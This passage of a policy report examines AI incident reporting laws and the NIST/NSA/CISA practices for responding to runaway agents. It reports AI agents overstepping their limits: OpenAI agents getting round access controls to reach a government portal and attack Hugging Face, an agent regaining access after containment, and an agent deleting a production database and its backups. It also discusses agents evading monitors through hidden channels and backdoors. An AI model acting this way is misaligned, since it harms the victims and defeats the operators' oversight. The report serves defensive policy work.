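The most important problem is that a company must usually wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model weights, but it cannot see the harm that happens on the thief's computers. By the time anyone connects the two, it may be too late to intervene. Gomez and colleagues would escalate early when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They mistakenly apply SB 53's whistleblower definition to reporting. The actual reporting definition is narrower, which strengthens their point.

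Under both laws, assessors also consider incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might score level 2 or 3 for severity, so an assessor who looked at each image separately would never escalate.

Other thresholds are hard to apply. To decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", an engineer would need a list of those obligations and a way to recognise breaches in the company's data. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are easy to measure, but they leave out a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. This criticism is fair for catastrophic risk but does not apply to loss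 of control, where a single injury is enough.

The last pattern is harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, which Gomez and colleagues calculate to be around 500,000 people, show risk factors for mental health emergencies such as psychosis or mania. There is no single event to report. Treating the condition as an incident would mean a permanent alert, but excluding it would leave half a million people outside the system.

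For these harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, a method from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, so it watches for losses above an agreed level. An AI company would likewise track the rate of a harm and raise the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 users normally show signs of crisis and the tolerance is 9. A week at 10 would require a report, and a slow rise over several months might too.

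Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures signs of mental health emergencies, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation leaves a person less able to form their own beliefs and make their own decisions. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025, but that figure can't be added to OpenAI's because the two companies measure different things. Companies would then need to measure continuously, rather than publish occasional studies, before anyone could set a tolerable rate.

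A tolerance can make an existing level of harm look acceptable just because it is stable. If 500,000 people are in danger every week, it is little comfort that the number is steady. The proposal allows for fixed limits as well as limits on change, and a regulator would probably want both. The regulator would also want to set the limits itself, since Gomez and colleagues warn that companies will otherwise choose their own baselines.

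Better rules would still miss incidents that leave no trace in a developer's records. According to Gomez and Machado, intelligence agencies and journalists, not AI companies, uncovered some of the state influence campaigns. For most types of incident, however, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues consider this an argument for compulsory reporting.

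### Thresholds from finance and nuclear power

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, covers IT failures at banks and other financial firms. It shows what thresholds look like when a regulator ties them to things that a firm can count. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, they include:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
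- effects in two or more EU member states
- a financial impact above €100,000

These figures are far below a billion dollars and far more precise than "serious harm". A bank's duty officer can estimate most of them on the first day. Firms must also add together incidents with the same root cause, so ten small failures of one piece of software can count as one large one.

The numbers suit a bank because an IT failure there usually interrupts a service. They would be a poor guide to control incidents, because an agent that enters a government server, reads some files and leaves everything running may affect no users. An AI version would also need to count other things, such as how many outside systems an agent entered or how long it ran after someone tried to stop it.

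Another approach defines incidents by the safety claims a developer has made. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose a grave threat, with test results supporting each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims is an incident. For example, if a developer claims that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the power grid, and then finds a non-expert getting that help, it has an incident to report whether or not the attack succeeds.

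Ortega, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, models his definition on industries that report failed safeguards as well as accidents. In 2024, for example, a US nuclear operator notified the regulator because a secondary containment facility, which helps to keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of order for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Ortega argues that his definition is also easier to apply than one based on whether an event "could plausibly" cause serious harm, because developers do much of the thinking in advance.

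Ortega admits that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible. He suggests that a government agency review each case and insist on broad claims, for example that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But almost any hacking incident weakens a claim that broad, so staff would again have to judge which incidents matter. Ortega does not set a standard for how much evidence weakens a claim.

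His proposal also covers only models that the public can use, although he notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. Without that extension, it would not have covered the two best-documented incidents of 2026, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

### The Medicare case as an example

The Medicare incident is a useful test because it fell between trivial and disastrous. The agent opened non-public files but apparently did not reach patient data. The table applies the eight questions to the incident.

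| Question | Likely answer | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causation | Yes | Hardly at all, once OpenAI had found the access |
| Scope | No exclusion applies | Hardly at all |
| Immediate escalation | Probably not | Whether OpenAI had "lost control" of an agent that it was not watching closely enough |
| Pattern | Uncertain | Whether the Hugging Face attack had the same root cause |
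| Harm | Yes, but below level 4 | How serious it is to open non-public files and write to a government server |
| Cross-border spread | Not by September | While the agent was active, only a company in another country could stop it |
| Irreversible harm | None known | What the agent saw or copied |
| Near miss | Yes | Whether an agent could do the same to a more sensitive system |

The most likely result is *alert*, which means OpenAI should tell Australia, and other governments should hear that agents may work around access restrictions. Two of the answers could change the result to *escalate*.

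One is loss of control, which could mean either that nobody could have stopped the agent or that it broke its limits and nobody noticed for weeks. Nothing suggests that the first happened here. The second did, and under that meaning the incident should have gone straight to international coordination. Gomez and colleagues classified the case of a coding agent that attacked a software maintainer as only an *alert*, which suggests the first, narrower meaning.

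The other is whether the incidents form a pattern. In both 2026 cases, OpenAI's agents got through barriers that kept them from completing a task. An assessor who considered this a shared root cause would score the two incidents together, and the Hugging Face attack was much more serious than the other. OpenAI attributes that attack to an unusual combination of events, which would be a reason to score them separately. The company under assessment therefore has an interest in the answer and also holds most of the evidence.

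Legal definitions give a different result. If the portal had belonged to an EU country, the AI Act's definition would probably not have covered the incident, because nobody was hurt, the portal was not irreversibly disrupted, and a breach of fundamental rights is hard to show when no personal data was involved. The definition could cover the incident if investigators later found that the agent had opened patient records. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, though there would be disagreement about whether the breach was serious enough to qualify.

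The incident almost certainly does not qualify under California's definition. It caused no death or injury and came nowhere near a catastrophe. The agent evaded a control, but the control belonged to the Australian government, and the law covers only deception of the developer. New York's repealed definition might have applied, because the agent acted in a way nobody had requested. Even then, a lawyer would have had to decide whether reading health statistics was evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties.

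All of this presupposes that someone knows about the incident, and until August nobody did.

### Loss of control still lacks a threshold

The uncertainty over loss of control in the Medicare example is a general problem. The California and New York laws both use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, and count it only once someone has died or been injured. They also do not supply the emergency threshold that RAND found missing from companies' safety frameworks in 2025. They require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but let each company decide when an incident becomes an emergency.

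The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closer because its definition of a control incident doesn't require injury. But the definition depends on whether the agent's uninstructed actions were "significant", which an engineer working at night would want help judging. Gomez and Machado list loss of control for immediate escalation, but also name it among the areas where definitions are weakest.

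A workable threshold would probably have to specify events that staff can observe, such as an agent regaining forbidden access after responders have cut it off, or a copy of a model running on a machine that its developer does not control. Under such a rule, an OpenAI agent's return to the internet on 7 July, after responders had revoked the agents' credentials, would have counted as an emergency several days before the attack on Hugging Face, if someone had been watching for it.

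## Notifying the authorities and sharing warnings

Once a company has decided that an incident is serious, it needs to tell someone who can act, such as a public authority, the organisation under attack, or another developer whose models have the same weakness. The EU and three US states have passed laws on notifying the authorities, but warnings to victims and other developers are largely voluntary.

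### Who must report, to whom and by when

Illinois adopted a law similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. They differ mainly in how soon a company must report an incident and to whom.

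| Regime | Who reports to whom | Deadline | First report must contain | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code | Under the Code: timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, cause, corrective action | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
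| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No fixed list; it may be incomplete | December 2027 or August 2028 | Set by each member state |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it arose from internal use | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
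| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California | January 2027 | As in New York |
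| US federal government | Nobody has to report AI-specific facts, though general cybersecurity duties may apply | None | Nothing | Not applicable | None |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act had been due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty is presumably postponed too. The amended text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website keeps the reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days.

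Article 55 does not say how many days "undue delay" is, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that signed it. They have two days to report when they know or reasonably suspect that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then provide an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Signatories must also look for incidents outside their own records, in news reports, research papers and incident databases. The Commission has published a template for their reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

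The state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers could therefore break the law by not reporting an incident and face no fine under it.

### The deadlines applied to one incident

Suppose all these duties are in force. A developer in California sells an AI system that balances an electricity grid in the EU, and also offers the underlying model in New York and Illinois. On Monday at 09:00, the developer's staff learn that the system has ignored commands to stop and burned out several transformers. Two workers are in hospital, and more people will be in danger if the fault spreads to the neighbouring grid.

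| Deadline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Warn the police, a public safety agency or another suitable authority, under all three state laws |
| Wednesday | Send first reports to the AI Office, under the Code, and to the national market surveillance authority, under Article 73 |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Report to the New York office and to both Illinois recipients |
| Tuesday of the third week | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services |
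| No deadline | Tell a US federal agency |

The state laws are least specific about the most urgent warning, leaving the developer to work out which authority is "appropriate". In this case it is probably a grid operator or emergency service in another country. A company that has not looked up the contact number beforehand could lose much of the first day.

The deadlines change if the staff only suspect on Monday that the model caused the damage. New York and Illinois count from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) takes to mean that the incident has definitely happened. If the staff needed three weeks to confirm the cause, California might not receive a report until five weeks after that Monday.

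If the system had broken in somewhere without hurting anyone, as in the Medicare case, the state deadlines would probably never start. Every deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so none of them helps before then. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU wants developers to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the early signs are often lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

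### What the authorities do with a report

European authorities have the clearest duty to act. After receiving a report under Article 73, the market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a product recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. It must also notify the Commission immediately. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, for example by testing a fix.

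It may be unclear which country's authorities a provider should notify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that cannot tell where an incident happened should use the business location of the deployer, the organisation using the system. For an agent that works across online services, that location could be far from the victim.

US states require much less of the agencies that receive reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review what developers send, and allows it to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It requires nothing more of the office and gives it no power to make a developer switch off a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires New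 York's office to review reports and to consider sending them to the attorney general. The office also collects the names of three contacts at each large developer, so officials should have someone to call with questions.

Neither Article 73 nor any of the three state laws requires the developer to warn the victim. The state agencies may pass reports on to other public bodies, but the laws do not mention private companies. If OpenAI had reported the July break-in to California, SB 53 would not have required anyone to tell Hugging Face.

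Large developers must also send all three states a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. When an incident in internal testing hurts nobody, as with OpenAI's two incidents, this summary may be the only required document where state officials would learn of it, and only if the company thought the incident was relevant to catastrophic risk.

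No authority appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and as of August 2026 a state register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no summary as filed. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All of these summaries will contain only anonymised totals. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies for California's legislators may have trade secrets blacked out. For now, nobody outside these agencies can tell whether developers are reporting diligently or not at all.

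### Warnings between companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum describes three categories:

- flaws that someone could exploit in a model, such as a jailbreak (a way round its safeguards) or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
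- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking

The Future of Life Institute found the details of implementation and use unclear, so outsiders cannot tell what a company may do with the information it receives. For instance, they cannot tell whether a member may use a rival's warning to improve its own products or pass the warning to a government. The Forum keeps this channel separate from mandatory reporting, in which it takes no part.

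An agent that breaks into someone else's computers does not fit the three categories well. The "threats" category covers attacks on models, not attacks by them, although the hacking skill that OpenAI's agents showed might count as a capability of concern. The bigger problem is that Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so a timely warning through this channel would have reached Google and Meta but not the company under attack.

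The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and power companies already share warnings about attacks through similar centres. The AI-ISAC would share information about threats to AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, so a water company could learn of a hijacked agent first found at a hospital. The centre still appears to be a proposal.

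### Legal protection for sharing

American companies that warn each other about hackers rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act shields them from civil liability when they share threat information with each other or with the government for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects competitors from antitrust claims and preserves legal privilege, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explains. Without the Act, companies may still share information, but they face more legal risk each time.

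Congress has not given the Act a long-term renewal. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and lawmakers revived it that November in a bill to reopen the federal government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the Act had since lapsed again and that the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. A week later, Congress had not agreed on a bill to fund the government beyond that date, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Such a bill would be an obvious place for another short extension.

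A longer extension of the cyber information-sharing law is stuck in the Senate. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations wrote in support on 1 November, as reported in MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate has not begun debating its own version of the bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

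Even a renewed Act might not cover all the important information about an AI incident. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The address of a server that an agent used in an attack should qualify. A transcript of an agent reasoning about how to get around its limits might not qualify if the agent has not yet attacked anyone, even though this is the kind of early warning other developers would most want.

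### Employees and other outsiders

Employees may report dangers that their company has not disclosed. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. In a court case over retaliation, if the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

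Few people qualify, though, because a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which helps if the company has broken a rule but may not if it has done something dangerous but legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. That group includes the METR and Redwood researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices in August.

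The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of these rules. New York's law has no whistleblower section. In all three states, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The agencies must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### What companies have published

The Future of Life Institute looked for published procedures for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Its most recent evidence dates from October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the companies may have published some since.

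It did find two promises about informing governments. Under its safety policy at the time, Anthropic would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the policy's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share information when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises cover what a model could do, but not what it has already done.

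Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also published reports, some very detailed, on people who misused their models. These reports are useful to defenders, but each company decides which cases to include and when to publish.

A company may have a procedure that it hasn't published. OpenAI told the Institute that it has formal incident response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. Chinese rules already require providers to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities, although the Institute notes that these rules are meant to control information, not to address catastrophic risks. The Institute did not test either company's claim, and OpenAI's handling of the June alert suggests that its thresholds did not work well for misbehaving agents.

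### The dispute over design

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* lists the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the most contentious points of the negotiations. Governor Hochul had proposed California's version, which allows 15 days and requires reports only of confirmed incidents. The legislature gave way on much of the rest of the bill but won the shorter deadline and a duty to report incidents reasonably believed to have occurred.

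The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and a hasty report can indeed send an agency after the wrong cause. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face attack 38 days after the alert that started its investigation, so even a 15-day deadline would have been too short for a thorough analysis, yet far too long for a warning. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and all three state laws let a company amend what it has filed, so a company can meet a short deadline by reporting only what it knows so far.

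The Forum also asks for precise duties. It is particularly worried that sharing information could accidentally trigger a reporting obligation. For example, one developer might tell another about a jailbreak, and the second might then find signs of it in its own logs. If the tip alone could start a 72-hour deadline, the second developer's lawyers might prefer not to receive tips.

Some people expect developers to under-report incidents because reporting invites bad publicity, lawsuits and an investigation, while there is a good chance that nobody will find out if they stay silent. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that not all developers were disclosing enough voluntarily. The Medicare case also supports this view, because OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about an access it had already discovered. A duty to report would have helped in that case only if it had covered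 more than the state laws do.

A reporting duty can be both precise and broad. "Report any case in which an agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission" is easier for an engineer to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the first rule would have covered both of OpenAI's incidents. The Forum's argument about precision is sound, but it does not support a high reporting threshold.

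The remaining disagreement is over penalties. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the state laws can fine, so the fine alone will not worry many companies, but lawsuits might. None of the three state laws gives a company immunity for what it reports, and in Illinois the report goes to the attorney general, who is also the official who would sue. A cautious lawyer will therefore read "reasonable belief" as narrowly as possible.

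The 2015 cybersecurity act takes the opposite approach, imposing no duty to share information but legally protecting those who do. There is little hard evidence that such protection produces more warnings. When the act lapsed in 2025, officials and executives feared that the government was receiving less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but this was a concern rather than a measured drop. Lawmakers could also combine the two approaches by fining companies that stay silent and barring the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. None of the three states has tried this so far.

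## Preparing and running the response inside an AI company

Reporting an incident to an authority does not stop a misbehaving agent. Usually only the company running the agent can do that, and its staff have to work out who acts and in what order while the agent is still active. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for this work, in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
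|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Limit what agents can do; 2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather and keep evidence; 6. Shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public |

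The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, like those OpenAI was testing in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on NIST's experience of testing frontier models and took comments from a working group of its AI consortium.

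The practices are voluntary, but a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If that happens, a company that ignored them and then harmed someone would find it harder to defend itself in court.

### What the agencies count as an incident

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that break a limit set by its operator. The limit can be implicit, since someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder should not have to forbid it from emailing the files to a stranger. An incident can qualify even if it involves no hacking and affects no one outside the company. Examples from NIST, NSA and CISA include agents moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

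A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident is caused by an AI system. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the incident is both, and the security team and the AI team may each assume the other is in charge.

The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Companies should use the full definition. An agent that switches off its own logging during a test has arguably had no real-world impact, but it has broken a limit, and staff can no longer see what it does next.

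A near miss is an event that creates a risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near misses can reveal a weak control before an agent gets past it. There may be very many of them, since the agencies tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit faults "frequently". Staff will need a way to separate routine failed attempts from those that almost succeeded.

### Name the people who can stop an agent

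A company first needs an incident lead to coordinate the response and a person with authority to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Both need deputies for nights and holidays. One person can hold both roles at a small company, but a larger one is better off separating them, because the lead will be busy establishing facts while someone else weighs the downsides of stopping.

It is hard to decide how senior the person with the power to stop AI work should be. An executive can accept the cost of halting an expensive run but may be asleep. A duty engineer is available but may be reluctant to act, or may misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. One solution is to let any duty engineer pause agents but require an executive to restart them. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want training runs, evaluations and deployments to start or resume only if senior leadership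 is satisfied with the risk. Letting engineers pause agents will fail if managers blame them for false alarms, because the rest of the team will learn to wait.

Agents can do a lot of damage before even a duty engineer looks at a screen. The agencies therefore recommend a written policy that software can enforce. The policy should cover failures of the monitoring system as well as misbehaviour by agents. If the monitor goes down, the agents should stop. But an automatic stop that is too sensitive will interrupt so much work that staff find a way to disable it.

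### Set severity levels

Severity levels tell the person on duty how fast to act and whom to wake. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set them in advance but list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each company needs its own scale. It could look like this:

| Level | Example | Who decides | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to reach a forbidden website and the network blocks it | Duty engineer | Record the attempt and look for others |
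| 2 | An agent uses an internal tool for something outside its task | Duty engineer | Freeze the agent and cancel its credentials |
| 3 | An agent gains administrator access or enters an outside system | Incident lead | Stop all similar agents and warn the victim |
| 4 | An agent regains access after containment, or copies model weights | Executive with authority to stop all work | Stop every run of that model family and call the government |

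The damage found so far is a poor guide to an incident's severity in the first hour, when responders have found little. On this scale, the signs of administrator-level control that OpenAI's responders saw on 5 July would have been enough for level 3, even before anyone knew that agents were cooperating.

Companies also need a rule for disagreements about an incident's severity level. Starting with the higher level may waste computing time and wake people unnecessarily, but that is usually better than giving the agent more time by starting with the lower one.

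### List every model, agent and credential

Responders can only stop the agents they know about. OpenAI's shutdown in July missed one version of its research model for days. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, urges organisations to keep an inventory of models, agents, access keys, datasets and the AI features built into other software. Farmer and Abutouq, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser, say the draft also calls for maps of how data moves through these systems.

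Staff can keep the inventory by hand, or the software that launches agents can update it. A manual list is easy to start but will soon be wrong if hundreds of agents start and stop each day. An automatic list leaves out any agents that staff launch another way, so someone should regularly compare it with the computing bill and the access keys in use.

The inventory should also cover past runs. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", a record of the version and settings, who approved them and any changes. If the company later discovers a fault in a test environment, it can look up the affected runs instead of rereading all of them.

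### Write the playbooks

A playbook should give the trigger, the first action, the person who takes it, the evidence to save and the people to call. CISA, one of the three agencies behind the practices, has admitted that it had to write a playbook during its own credential leak in 2026, even though leaked credentials are among the most familiar problems in cybersecurity. An AI company should therefore not assume that it already has a playbook for something as new as a runaway agent.

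Too many playbooks can be as bad as too few. Nobody will find the right one among fifty at three in the morning, while a single general playbook tends to amount to "investigate and contain". A frontier developer could start with five situations:

- an agent gets out of its test environment
- an agent misuses access that it is supposed to have
- someone steals a model's weights
- an attacker hijacks a customer's agent
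- an outside organisation reports that one of the company's agents is in its systems

The first few steps should be the same in all five, because responders will not know at first which situation they are in.

Farmer and Abutouq note that the draft profile would include key suppliers in incident planning. Responders also need an AI model that will not refuse to analyse attack code. Hugging Face had to find one in the middle of its investigation. The agencies also recommend drills to find faults in the playbook before an incident.

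### Limit what agents can reach

Responders can only use the controls that engineers have already built. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, running it where possible on machines that the company uses once and discards, and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway. An agent might outlast a shutdown by copying its model's weights or by running the model where nobody is monitoring it, so engineers should pay particular attention to both.

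Restrictions make agents less convenient, so people who want a task finished will be tempted to loosen them. Loose restrictions hurt PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, in May 2026. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. A confirmation step might have prevented the deletion, and backups that the agent couldn't access with its credentials would have made it much less serious.

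The agencies want companies to monitor the model, the software around it, the computers and the network, and to keep the monitoring records out of the agents' reach. The TechRadar article argues that this list leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions that let an agent act in other services. Those services keep their own logs, which the agent does not write. The writer's company sells security products, but the point is good, especially for agents that customers use, because a business that rents an agent from a vendor may have no other independent record of what the agent did.

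### Stop the agents and cancel their access

The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected agents and pausing similar ones when an alert looks real, according to the National Law Review. "Similar" could mean agents that run the same model or work in the same environment. Every copy of a model may share a tendency it learned in training, while a badly configured test exposes every model in it to the same fault. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers including OpenAI, traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to one faulty test scenario, SC Media reports. Pausing a single developer's model would have left that fault in place for the others. Responders should pause both groups until they know the cause.

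Responders have to choose between ending an agent's process and freezing it. Ending the process is more certain to stop the agent but can destroy evidence in the computer's memory. Even more evidence can be lost on single-use machines, which the company discards after the job, so it must send logs to separate storage while the agent is running. Freezing the process preserves more evidence, but the agent's credentials still work and any program it started elsewhere keeps running.

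Responders therefore need to cancel credentials at almost the same moment. Cancelling only the credentials the agent used causes less disruption but depends on complete logs. Cancelling every credential it could have read may interrupt services that customers rely on, but is usually safer for a level 3 incident. Changing a password may not be enough, since tokens issued earlier can remain valid.

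Even thorough cancellation may leave a route open, as it did at OpenAI in early July. The agencies also tell responders to look for hidden communication channels and for backdoors, pieces of code that would let an agent back in.

### Preserve the evidence

Investigators need the model's weights, copies saved earlier in training, the test environment, the network logs and a record of the actions that safeguards blocked. Blocked actions are easy to overlook because they had no effect, but they can reveal what the agent was trying to do. The agencies also want time-stamped, tamper-resistant records of each agent's steps and reasoning.

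A company that saves too little evidence will never be able to answer some questions about an incident. But saving everything may mean keeping customers' private data for longer than the law allows, and it creates another store of model weights that thieves could target. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their practices for saving evidence with their privacy duties and deletion schedules beforehand. Otherwise, an automatic deletion rule could erase the evidence while lawyers are still discussing it.

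The records may be too long for people to read in full. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that AI models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A closely related model may share the original model's blind spots, or could conceivably excuse its behaviour. A developer that normally uses only its own models would have to arrange access to another company's model or run one with public weights.

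### Find out how far the problem went

Responders then check whether other agents took part or got past the same control. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might never have learned of those two cases.

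Investigators should search back to the day the fault first appeared, which may be long before the first alert. If nobody knows that date, they can start from when the model or test environment came into use. The search is slow, and managers will be under pressure to announce the full extent of the incident early. Managers should describe what staff have searched so far and avoid saying that nothing else happened.

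### Tell the people affected

The agencies ask companies to notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Companies should also give timelines and transcripts to the victims' responders. This kind of evidence was missing from OpenAI's first conversation with Hugging Face in July.

A first warning can be brief, but it should give the time of the access, the systems involved, any credentials to replace, and the name of an engineer to call. Companies often wait for more certainty. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach involving its Gemini model, according to TechRadar. A false warning is embarrassing, but victims can't replace a stolen key if they don't know about the intrusion. Lawyers can approve a standard message in advance, so staff only need to fill in the facts. Reports to authorities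 follow their own deadlines and should not delay the warning.

The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report control incidents, so that a victim's message does not end up with customer support. They give the victim less help with its own response. TechRadar points out that none of the organisations affected in 2026 was training or testing an agent when it was hit, so none was part of the main audience for the practices.

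### Rebuild and test before restarting

To recover, engineers rebuild from verified copies of the weights, software and tool settings, and patch or report any flaws that the agent exploited. The newest copy saves the most work, but the agent may have altered it. An older copy is safer if someone has checked it against a record that the agent could not change.

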